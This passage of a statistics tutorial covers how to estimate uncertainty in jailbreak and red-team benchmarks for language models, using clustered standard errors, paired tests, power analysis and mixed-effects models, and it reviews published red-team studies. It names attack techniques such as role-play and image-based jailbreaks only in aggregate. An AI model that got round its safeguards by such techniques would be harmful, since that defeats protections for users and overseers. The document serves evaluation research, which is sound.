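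The analyst draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of successes observed in each family. The analyst then resamples the θ values using those weights and takes the middle 95% as the interval. With Bowyer and colleagues' priors, the interval for A is roughly 16% to 52%.

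This result depends on the statistical model more than the simulations suggest. Bowyer and colleagues generated their clustered data from the same beta distribution they used to analyze it. Coverage stayed close to ideal when they tested a wrong prior for θ, but they kept the same prior for d throughout. That prior puts half its weight on correlations above about 0.6, which suits model A but could make intervals too wide for a benchmark whose families barely differ.

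Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran similar simulations for texts written by the same people, who play the part of attack families. With 5 to 50 people, about 30 texts each and a true rate of 90%, an interval that ignored the clustering had coverage of only about 65%. Two methods came close to 95%:

- **An adjusted formula.** The analyst replaces the number of texts in the Wilson interval, or in the similar Agresti–Coull interval, with the effective sample size. A further reduction allows for the small number of people. With 20 people, the Agresti–Coull version had coverage of 94.7%.
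- **A hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts.** This draws people with replacement and then draws texts with replacement within each person. Before starting, the analyst adds one imaginary person with one success and one failure, which keeps the interval from collapsing when rates are near 0% or 100%. Its coverage was also 94.7% with 20 people. A cluster bootstrap with the same imaginary person reached 91.7%.

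With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap was instead too cautious, and Anglin recommends the cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts. Ten scripts per family falls between these two cases. The correlation in Anglin's simulations was also only about 0.1, so they don't directly cover data like A's.

The table compares the methods on the same 100 outcomes.

| Method | Scope of the claim | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
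|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling scripts within each family | New scripts, same ten families | 3.4 | 23% to 37% |
| Naive bootstrap | Scripts picked one by one from a pool | 4.6 | 21% to 39% |
| Miller's clustered formula, multiplier 1.96 | New families | 10.3 | 10% to 50% |
| Cluster bootstrap, percentiles | New families | 10.3 | 11% to 51% |
| Family averages, t multiplier | New families | 10.9 | 5% to 55% |
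| Wild cluster bootstrap | New families | – | 5% to 57% |
| Anglin's adjusted Wilson interval | New families | – | 12% to 57% |
| Beta-binomial model | New families | – | 16% to 52% |

The methods for new families give similar upper ends, between 50% and 57%, but their lower ends vary more, from 5% to 16%. Unlike the Wilson and beta-binomial intervals, the t interval is symmetric around 30% and doesn't account for the fact that rates can't go below zero. Bowyer and colleagues dislike t intervals for binary data, partly because they become uselessly wide in very small samples. With ten families the t interval is still usable, and anyone can check it with a calculator. An analyst who reports it should add that its lower end is probably too low.

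### What repeated attempts can and cannot reduce

Running every script several times seems like an easy way to get more data. It does help, but only with one part of the uncertainty. Suppose there are G families with m scripts each, and each script gets K attempts. If the result is the average success rate over all attempts, its variance is

σ²(family)/G + σ²(script)/(Gm) + σ²(attempt)/(GmK).

The first term comes from differences between families, the second from differences between scripts in the same family, and the third from randomness in the model's responses. Increasing K shrinks only the third term. Adding more scripts per family shrinks the second and third, and only adding more families shrinks all three.

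For A, the family variance is about 0.106. The script and attempt variances add up to about 0.116, and one attempt per script isn't enough to separate them. Repeating attempts would help most if the whole 0.116 came from randomness between attempts, but even then, infinitely many attempts per script would lower the standard error only from 10.9 to 10.3 points.

Repeating each script helps more when the scripts are independent, or when the claim is only about the scripts tested. Miller gives an example with independent questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

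Counting repeated attempts as new scripts is a serious error. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each with the temperature at zero, so the answers to a scenario hardly varied. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered 120 prompts five times each. Answers to the same prompt were less correlated, at 0.258, but the 2,400 answers gave only about as much information as 407 independent ones.

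Lowering the temperature to get steadier results is not a solution either. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering different true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness between attempts but triples the variance between questions. The model may also behave differently at the new temperature, and then the test no longer measures the model that people use.

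### When scripts share both a technique and a request

So far, each script has belonged to one family. But if testers use each of ten techniques on the same ten requests, every script shares its technique with nine others and its request with nine more. Clustering by technique alone doesn't account for the link between scripts that share a request.

*Two-way clustering* accounts for both. The analyst adds the variance clustered by technique to the variance clustered by request, then subtracts the variance computed as if all scripts were independent. Without the subtraction, each script's own variance would be counted twice.

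The invented data do not record which request each script used, but they limit how much the requests could matter. Family 1 succeeded on nine of its ten scripts and family 2 on eight, so the successes can't all come from a few requests. If all ten families used the same ten requests, the most uneven possible split would be 7, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 successes per request. Two-way clustering would then raise Miller's standard error only from 10.3 to 11.0 points, because technique matters so much for A that the choice of requests adds little.

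In another benchmark the requests could matter more, for example if a model refuses every request about weapons but few about fraud. MacKinnon and colleagues advise thinking about where the correlations come from before choosing the clusters, because the method assumes that different clusters are independent. There are also formal tests, such as those in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023), but ten families probably provide little data for them.

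The right clusters also depend on the claim. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares named jailbreak methods, giving each the same number of calls to the model. It resamples the harmful requests and keeps the methods fixed, which makes sense because the comparison is about those particular methods. Its intervals cover the uncertainty from using a limited set of requests but don't show how another method would perform.

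### If the ten families are all that matter

A developer might object that the ten families are the techniques the company chose to defend against, not a random sample, so there is no reason to add error for families outside the list. Anglin raises the same issue for texts, asking whether the available data are a sample of the cases that matter or all of them.

If the list is complete, the objection is correct. A company that checks each release against ten required techniques can use the standard error of 3.4 points and report 23% to 37%. It should name the techniques next to the figure, since the result applies only to them.

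For a case between these two positions, suppose 12 families exist and the testers picked ten of them at random. Only two are then untested, and the standard error is about 5.4 points. The standard error rises toward 10.9 points as the number of possible families grows.

For claims about security in general, the list of families is rarely complete, so the wider interval is the better one. But it applies to new families only if they come from the same pool as the ten in the benchmark. That is doubtful, because testers favor well-known techniques, which developers may already have patched. *Beyond Detection* states that its intervals describe variation across the scenario families its designers constructed, and warns against reading them as guarantees about real use.

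## Testing whether two models differ on the same scripts

Model B's success rate of 20% has an interval of about 3% to 37% for new families, calculated in the same way as A's 5% to 55%. The heavy overlap between these intervals is a poor test of whether the models differ, because both rates come from the same 100 scripts. If the testers happened to write unusually strong attacks, both rates will be too high, but the gap between them may still be about right. The comparison should therefore use an interval calculated for the gap itself.

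### Why it helps to use the same scripts

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses exams to explain the advantage of testing two models on the same questions. If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, B may have had easier questions. If they took the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that B is better.

The formula for the variance of a difference shows how much more:

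Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

For a single script, the outcome against A has a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and the outcome against B has a variance of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The covariance measures how much the two outcomes vary together. If they were unrelated, 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of scripts would succeed against both models. The actual figure is 16%, so the covariance is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. The variance of the difference is 0.21 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.17, compared with 0.37 for two separate sets of scripts. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points with pairing and 6.1 without it.

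Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require the outcome of every script against both models, and published reports often give only the totals. For such cases, Wang's rule of thumb, based on many benchmarks and model pairs, is that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score. Here the rule gives 0.21 instead of the true 0.17, which is close enough for a quick check.

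The gain is larger when the analyst treats whole families as the sample, because most families that work on model A also work on model B.

| Standard error of the gap (points) | Separate scripts for each model | Same scripts for both |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts treated as independent | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Families treated as the sample | 13.3 | 6.5 |

### Four tests of the same ten points

A *p-value* is the probability of a gap in either direction at least as large as the observed one, if the models were equally vulnerable. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

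The *unpaired test* divides the gap by the standard error for separate scripts. That gives 10/6.1 = 1.64 and a p-value of 0.10. It would be the right test if A and B had been tested on separate sets of 100 independent scripts.

*McNemar's test* takes into account that both models faced the same scripts. Scripts with the same outcome against both models don't help show which is more vulnerable, so the test uses only the 14 that worked just on A and the 4 that worked just on B. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of these 18 scripts would be as likely to work just on A as just on B, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would be 0.03. This exact version of the test tends to be too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split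 and gives 0.02 here.

Pairing turns an inconclusive result into a significant one, but this calculation assumes that the scripts are independent, which they aren't. The resulting error can be large. In one set of simulations with ten clusters, *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) found that a standard test that ignored the clusters rejected a true hypothesis 49% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The error is smaller for A and B. If the true standard error is 6.5 points and the analyst uses 4.1, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 21% of the time.

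A *t test on the family differences* avoids this. The analyst subtracts B's successes from A's in each family, which gives 1, 5, 4, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, −2 and 0 scripts out of ten. In percentage points, the differences have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20.5. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives the standard error of 6.5 points. With the t multiplier of 2.26 for ten families, the interval runs from −5 to +25 points, and p is 0.16.

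Medical researchers have a version of McNemar's test for the same problem. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers with their relatives' answers, and each patient-relative pair answered several questions. The adjusted test squares the sum of the cluster differences and divides the result by the sum of the squared differences. For A and B, this gives 1.0²/0.48 = 2.08, with a p-value of 0.15.

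In the *sign-flip test*, the analyst flips the signs of the ten family differences in every possible way, as in the wild cluster bootstrap. The differences don't need to follow a bell curve. In 256 of the 1,024 patterns, the total is at least ten scripts in either direction, so p is 0.25. The test does require symmetry, which was doubtful for A's success rates. Symmetry is more plausible here because, if A and B were interchangeable, a family that favors one by five scripts could just as well have favored the other by five.

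*On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of test for data with few clusters, because it doesn't require many clusters or similar ones. It needs at least six to reach significance at the 5% level, since five clusters allow only 32 sign patterns and the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. The invented data just meet this minimum with six families, because the other four show no difference and flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. Even if family 9 had gone the other way, so that no family favored A, the p-value would have been 0.03.

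The t test and the sign-flip test disagree less than their p-values suggest. Half of the 256 patterns give a total of exactly ten, and the sign-flip test counts all of these ties against the claim. The gaps it doesn't reject at the 5% level range from −3 to +25 points, almost the same as the t interval.

None of these tests suits a claim about more scripts from the same ten families. For that claim, the analyst should calculate the standard error using only the variation within families, which lowers it to 3.8 points and p to about 0.01.

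| Method | What the p-value assumes about the scripts | 95% interval for the gap (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired test | Two separate sets, each picked one by one | −2 to +22 | 0.10 |
| McNemar's exact test | One shared set, picked one by one | +2 to +18 | 0.03 |
| Variation within families only | New scripts from the same ten families | +2 to +18 | 0.01 |
| t test on family differences | New families | −5 to +25 | 0.16 |
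| Sign-flip test | New families | −3 to +25 | 0.25 |

(The interval beside McNemar's test comes from the paired standard error of 4.1 points.)

Pairing strengthens the evidence because it removes the effect of script difficulty that both models share. Accounting for clustering then weakens it because the gap varies by technique, from five scripts in family 2 to minus two in family 9. An analyst who planned to make a claim about new families, as in the earlier example plan, has to report the result as inconclusive. It would be wrong to switch to McNemar's test because its result is more favorable, or to conclude that the models are equally safe when the data are compatible with a gap of 20 points.

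### How many families a comparison needs

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. In large samples, a test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors. With only ten families, the gap must be about 3.15 standard errors. The standard error here is 6.5 points, so the smallest gap this benchmark can reliably detect is 3.15 × 6.5, or about 20 points. If the true gap were ten points, the t test would detect it only a little more than a quarter of the time.

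Detecting a ten-point gap with 80% power would take about 35 families of ten scripts. Detecting a five-point gap, the difference that matters in the example plan, would take about 135. These figures depend on a standard deviation estimated from ten families. That estimate could easily be a third too high or well below the true value, so detecting a ten-point gap could take anywhere from about 18 to 110 families.

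Writing more variants of the existing techniques takes much less work than finding 25 new ones, but it reduces only the variation within families, as with a single model's rate. In the invented data, about two-thirds of the variance of the gap comes from real differences between families in how much they favor one model, so extra variants help little.

| Design | Total scripts | Standard error (points) | Gap detected with 80% power (points) |
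|---|---|---|---|
| 10 families × 10 scripts | 100 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 10 families × 20 scripts | 200 | 5.9 | 19 |
| 10 families, unlimited scripts | – | 5.2 | 17 |
| 20 families × 5 scripts | 100 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 20 families × 10 scripts | 200 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 50 families × 2 scripts | 100 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 35 families × 10 scripts | 350 | 3.5 | 10 |

Twenty families of five scripts are slightly better than ten families, however many scripts each of the ten contains. Fifty families of two would be better still, although two scripts are too few to show much about how reliably any one technique works.

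Repeated attempts can make a comparison on independent questions much more sensitive. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, two models answer 198 questions, and collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang finds that in paired comparisons on ordinary benchmarks, the randomness of the answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable gap is about 11 points with separate questions and single answers. Pairing reduces it to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

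Wang's result probably doesn't hold for attack families, where the 5.2-point limit also applies to repeated attempts. Those attempts would still be worth running if the testers had no new techniques to add.

### Comparing more than two models

Leaderboards compare many models, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm among four identical models would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated this case and got 19%. This is lower because the pairs share models, so their errors tend to coincide, but it is still almost four times the intended 5%.

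The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The same paper applied both to six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterward.

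Even a large benchmark may not show which of two models is better. *evalci* applied Holm's method to nine models on a test of 14,042 questions, and could not determine the better model in three of the eight pairs that were adjacent in the ranking.

With few families, the correction can make it impossible to show that any two models differ, however lopsided the results. Eight models form 28 pairs, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/28 = 0.0018, but the sign-flip test with ten families can never give a p-value below 2/1,024 = 0.0020. An analyst can avoid this by choosing fewer comparisons in advance, such as each new model against the one already in use. Another option is the Romano–Wolf method, which *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies to leaderboards. It resamples the data to estimate how large the biggest gap among all the pairs would be by chance, which accounts for the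 overlap between comparisons. With ten families, though, it has the same weaknesses as the cluster bootstrap.

A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. If one of eight models is significantly worse than three others and significantly better than two, its range is fourth to sixth. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) built such ranges for 15 models on exam questions from 57 subjects, each asked with 100 different prompt wordings. When they counted every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the ranges overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. The average differences between models were the same in both analyses, but the standard errors were larger in the second because it estimated how the models would compare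 on new subjects.

Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a margin chosen in advance, rather than zero. With thousands of questions, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant, but this rarely happens with a hundred scripts.

Comparing the models on each family separately multiplies the comparisons again, but an overall rate can hide real differences. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested three defending models against attacking models in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 25 times in 315 against Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 times in 315 against GPT-5.4, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.57). But in a scenario about protecting a password, Opus failed 9 times in 15 and GPT-5.4 once. With 21 scenarios, some gaps will look large by chance, and the best way to check them is to collect new data. Jain and colleagues reran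 the scenarios with the most striking gaps, using more attempts. In the password scenario, Opus then failed 30 times in 60 and GPT-5.4 6 times.

### A paired benchmark with eight systems

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, is a large real example of a paired design. Maple and colleagues sent 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, to all eight systems, both plain and rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The analysis covers eleven attacks because the judge could not handle a twelfth. Each system's *resilience gap* is its rate of unsafe responses under attack minus its rate on the plain prompts. Since both rates come from the same requests, the harmfulness of the requests largely cancels out.

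The average unsafe rate rose from 11.08% without attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. Among the five larger ones, GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

Maple and colleagues publish no margins of error for these results. They explain that a margin would cover only sampling error, while their judge makes too many mistakes to ignore, and that all the attack prompts derive from a few seeds. They publish each system's overall gap but, for the same reason, withhold its results for individual kinds of harm.

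The published averages are enough to calculate rough margins of error. The gaps for the 11 kinds of harm range from −2.6 points for sexual content to 15.1 for violent crimes. A t test that treats these 11 gaps as the sample gives an interval of about 4 to 11 points for the average gap, and the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.003. So for these eight systems and these attacks, the rise does not depend on which kinds of harm the benchmark includes.

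A claim about systems beyond these eight has to treat the eight as the sample, which makes the evidence much weaker. The overall average and the figure for the smaller systems imply that the five larger ones had an average gap close to zero. Even if all the systems in each size group had the same gap, the interval for the average gap would run from about −2 to 17 points. Any differences within the groups would widen it.

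The results for single systems are also less certain than they look. Each system's plain rate comes from 264 prompts, so a rate of 11% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way from the choice of prompts alone. Pairing would narrow the margin for the gap somewhat, and differences between attacks would widen it. A gap of 3.3 points, as for GPT-OSS 120B, could easily be due to chance.

Judge error adds uncertainty that is hard to quantify. On a calibration set of attacked responses, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. That rate can't apply to the whole benchmark. If it did, even a system that never complied would appear unsafe 37.9% of the time, yet the average unsafe rate under attack was only 18.65%. Without the right error rate, no one can correct the results, and a negative gap might only mean that the judge raises fewer false alarms on attacked responses. Maple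 and colleagues also suggest that the system may have failed to understand the rewritten prompt, or recognized the jailbreak and refused.

The unsafe rate under attack is more useful than the gap for choosing between systems, because even a system with a genuine negative gap may be less safe than the alternatives. A system that goes from 20% unsafe to 15% under attack has a gap of −5 points, and one that goes from 1% to 3% has a gap of +2, but the second is far safer in both conditions.

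The difference between smaller and larger systems is the most striking result, and Maple and colleagues rightly call it preliminary. There are 56 ways to pick three systems out of eight. If all three smaller systems had larger gaps than all five larger ones, a test that reshuffles the size labels would give a p-value of 2/56, or about 0.04, the strongest result possible with three smaller and five larger systems.

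The result also depends on how the systems are grouped. The larger group includes Gemma 4 31B, which is not much bigger than a 24-billion-parameter system in the smaller group. Moving Gemma to the smaller group would cut that group's average gap from about 21 points to less than 16. The attacks may also have favored the larger systems, because the team chose attack settings by trying them on three models, two of which were small. One of those two, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight systems tested, and a version of it helped write the prompts for one attack. The results justify testing more systems of each size, preferably several sizes from the same developer, but they don't establish that larger models resist jailbreaks better.

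## Modelling scripts and attack families with mixed effects

In the invented data, the gap between models A and B ranges from 50 points in family 2 to −20 points in family 9. Some of that variation is real, and some comes from having only ten scripts per family. A *mixed-effects model* separates the two. It can also handle many models, several human raters and unequal numbers of scripts, which a t test on family differences can't easily do.

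### The terms of the model

If an attack succeeds with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 30% chance has −0.85. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add up several effects without ever predicting a probability below 0 or above 1. For script i, from family f, sent to model m,

log-odds of success = β₀ + βₘ + F(f) + S(i) + I(m,f).

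- **β₀**, the intercept, is the log-odds for model B on a typical script from a typical family.
- **βₘ** is the extra vulnerability of model A, and is zero for B.
- **F(f)** is the strength of the family against both models.
- **S(i)** is the strength of the script compared with the rest of its family.
- **I(m,f)** is the *model-by-family interaction*. It is positive when a family works better against a model than the other terms predict.

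The analyst estimates βₘ as a *fixed effect*, a separate number for each model, because A and B are the models in question. The last three terms are *random effects*. The analyst treats them as draws from bell curves centered on zero and estimates how wide each curve is. The squared widths are the *variance components*. (With no family terms, this becomes a version of the Rasch model from educational testing.)

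For a claim about only the ten families in the benchmark, the analyst should make the family terms fixed instead.

### Why random families are not enough

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized experiments that tested people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. The statistics allowed for the choice of people but not for the choice of words, so a significant result might not hold for other words. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The same problem arises when a study tests a model on a small set of attack families and then draws conclusions about attacks in general.

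Adding a *random intercept* for each word, or each family, solves only part of the problem. It allows some items to be harder than others under every condition, but a *random slope* is needed to allow the difference between conditions to vary from item to item. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily, 2013) showed in simulations that models with only random intercepts produced far too many false positives when that difference varied. F(f) is a random intercept, and the model-by-family interaction acts as a random slope.

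### The invented data by hand

Fitting the logistic model takes software. But since every family has ten scripts and both models faced all of them, the same decomposition works by hand on the success rates:

1. The ten family gaps have a standard deviation of 20.5 points, so their variance is 0.0422.
2. Each script's own difference is 1, 0 or −1. Within families, these differences have a variance of 0.147, which contributes 0.0147 to the variance of a ten-script average.
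3. Subtracting this noise leaves 0.0276. Its square root is about 17 points, the estimated true spread of the gap across families.

So the gap averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 17 points across families. If the true gaps follow a bell curve, a little more than a quarter of families work better against B than against A, even though B looks safer on average.

The same method gives the other variance components.

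| Source of variation | Variance | Share | Effect on the A-minus-B gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.062 | 32% | Cancels |
| Script within family | 0.044 | 23% | Cancels |
| Model-by-family interaction | 0.014 | 7% | Shrinks only with more families |
| Remainder | 0.073 | 38% | Shrinks with more scripts |

The remainder includes scripts that happen to suit one model, as well as luck on a single attempt.

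Each model has its own interaction and remainder, so both count twice in the variance of the gap:

2 × 0.0138/10 + 2 × 0.0733/100 = 0.0042.

The square root is 6.5 points, the same standard error as in the t test on family differences. The interaction is 7% of the total variance, but it accounts for most of this error because the formula divides it by ten families instead of 100 scripts.

If the analyst leaves the interaction out, its variation goes into the remainder, which rises from 0.073 to 0.086. The formula then divides all of that variation by 100, the number of scripts. The standard error falls to 4.1 points, and the p-value falls from 0.16 to about 0.02. These results are nearly the same as those of the paired test that ignored families, although this model has a random effect for every family and every script.

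The 17-point estimate is rough because it comes from only ten families. Assuming normal distributions, a 95% interval for the true spread runs from about 6 to 36 points.

### Partial pooling

A developer may want to know which techniques A handles worse than B. The observed gap of 50 points in family 2 is probably too high, because the most extreme of ten noisy results usually owes something to luck. Using the overall average of 10 points for every family would ignore real differences. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two. The weight on a family's own result is

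true variance / (true variance + noise) = 0.0276 / 0.0422 = 0.65.

The estimate for family 2 is therefore 10 + 0.65 × (50 − 10) = 36 points. Family 9's observed gap of −20 points gives an estimate of about −10, and a family with no observed gap gets an estimate of 3 or 4 points. The weight depends on how much data a family has. If family 2 had the same observed gap but only two scripts, its estimate would be 21 points, and with 100 scripts it would be 48.

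*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether language models help beginners with five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted models that analyzed each task separately and models that used partial pooling. They chose one with partial pooling after comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit.

Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one family to differ from the rest. If a developer has patched A against one well-known template, the family that uses that template does not come from the same bell curve as the others, and partial pooling will wrongly pull its estimate toward theirs. The analyst should add a fixed effect for patched techniques or analyze that family separately.

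### Typical scripts and average success rates

A logistic mixed model can produce success rates that look wrong beside the raw data because its coefficients are *conditional*, meaning that they describe a script of typical strength, whereas an attack success rate is *marginal*, meaning that it averages over weak and strong scripts. When most scripts fail, a few strong ones can raise the average well above the rate for a typical script.

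If the random effects have a total variance of σ², a standard approximation converts one to the other:

marginal log-odds ≈ conditional log-odds × 1/√(1 + 0.346σ²).

The difference can be large, as in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025). In that study, 26 red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half with an image, and sent each one to four models. Then 17 annotators rated the responses for harm. The mixed model had a variance of 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for annotators, a total of 4.10, so the factor is 0.64. Multiplying the published log-odds by this factor brings the mixed model's estimates close to the observed rates.

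| Model | Typical prompt | After conversion | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2.8% | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 30.9% | 37% | 39% |
| Pixtral 12B | 71.5% | 64% | 62% |

For GPT-4o, most of the remaining difference comes from combining prompts with images and text-only prompts. Converting the two separately gives 8% with images and 28% for text only, close to the observed rates of 8% and 30%.

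A reader who took 6.7% as GPT-4o's success rate would be off by a factor of almost three. Analysts comparing success rates should report marginal figures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gets them by simulation, drawing many random effects, converting each result to a probability and averaging the probabilities. Conditional coefficients from different statistical models are also hard to compare, because adding a random effect usually makes the other coefficients larger even with the same data.

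### What red-team studies have found

In Van Doren and Ford's study, differences between prompts account for about half the variance that the fixed effects leave unexplained (3.67 out of 7.39 on the log-odds scale), and differences between annotators account for 6%. The total includes the randomness of a single outcome, which has a fixed variance of 3.29 in a logistic model.

Van Doren and Ford used only random intercepts, with no term for how a particular prompt affects a particular model. Each response received about 16 ratings, and their analysis treats these almost as 16 separate pieces of evidence about the model. The analysis puts GPT-4o and Claude nearly 18 standard errors apart. If we count each response once, the eight-point gap between them is about four standard errors, which is still convincing.

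A smaller difference is less well supported. In the mixed model, GPT-4o is significantly more vulnerable than Claude on prompts with images (p = 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons). The observed rates are 8% for GPT-4o and 7% for Claude on 363 prompts. If we count each response once and ignore the pairing, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so a one-point gap is weak evidence of any difference. The mixed model also has no term for who wrote each prompt, although each red teamer wrote 28 on average.

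A follow-up by Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), *Same Model, Different Weakness*, has the same limitation. They translated the 363 scenarios behind those prompts into Mexican Spanish and tested four newer models in both languages. Nine raters per language produced 52,272 ratings. The standard deviation between prompts was 1.74 on the log-odds scale, compared with about 1.0 (calculated from the published contrasts) between models. Choosing different prompts could therefore change a success rate a lot.

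Random intercepts for prompts keep comparisons between attack techniques from looking too precise, because each prompt uses one technique. Role-play had 3.14 times the odds of success of a technique that adds distracting noise, with a wide interval of 1.54 to 6.04. The odds ratio for GPT-5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.43, with an interval of 1.32 to 1.56. That interval is narrow because it leaves out how the gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt.

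This affects Ford and colleagues' main finding, that the safety ranking changes with language. In English, attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against Pixtral Large and 31.2% against Qwen Omni. In Spanish, the rates were 32.0% and 35.6%. The gap between the models changed by 23 points, about six standard errors when each response counts once, so language clearly affects these two models differently. The reversal depends on the 3.6-point gap in Spanish, which has a standard error of about 2.5, and is much less certain than the published interval suggests.

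Prompts mattered less in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026), which attached different attack images to the same 313 harmful requests. The standard deviations between prompts were 0.76 and 0.64 in the two main experiments, so prompts accounted for only 11% to 15% of the unexplained variance. One likely reason is that these prompts differed only in the request, while each of Van Doren and Ford's prompts also had its own attack method.

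### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers use variance components to find out whether a ranking of students would hold if the questions or examiners changed. Researchers have recently applied this approach, called *generalizability theory*, to language-model testing. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. *Relative error* includes only the components that can change a ranking. *Absolute error* also includes those that raise or lower every score together, as an unusually strong set of attack families would.

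A *decision study* then uses the components to predict how reliable a different design would be. The earlier comparison of ten families of ten scripts with 20 families of five was a small decision study.

Whether an interaction counts as error depends on the decision being made. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a model that works especially well with one *scaffold*, the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. This interaction is useful to know for a buyer choosing a model and scaffold together, but it is error in a ranking of models alone. Similarly, a company that faces only attacks from family 2 should care about the gap in that family rather than the average gap across all ten.

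*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to five models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance, so a model's relative safety depended heavily on the benchmark. The paper also reported a *generalizability coefficient*, the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. Three alternative analyses gave 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, and all three intervals included zero. The data therefore couldn't show that the safety ranking would hold up on other benchmarks, but five models are too few to conclude that the ranking was meaningless.

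### Too few families, and cells with no successes

With few families, the software may estimate the interaction as exactly zero. This happens when the observed family gaps vary no more than they would from noise alone. If the true spread were 10 points, a benchmark of ten families with ten scripts each would produce an estimate of zero about one time in five. The analysis would then be the same as one with no interaction, and its standard error would be too small. A zero estimate is therefore a poor reason to drop the term. Also reporting the t test on family differences is a useful check.

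*Separation* occurs when a group of outcomes contains only failures or only successes. In the invented data, six of the 20 combinations of model and family have no successes. If the analyst gives every combination its own fixed effect, the best-fitting log-odds for each of those six is minus infinity. Software can't report an infinite estimate, so it may print a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error, or never finish. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) warns that these symptoms don't always appear together, so a normal-looking printout doesn't rule out separation.

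Chen and colleagues had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the 313 requests with a noise-filled attack image succeeded, compared with 22% when the image was relevant to the request. They treat Claude's large coefficient as descriptive only and rely mainly on paired tests. A provider's filter may have blocked some of the requests, in which case the zero is weak evidence about the model itself.

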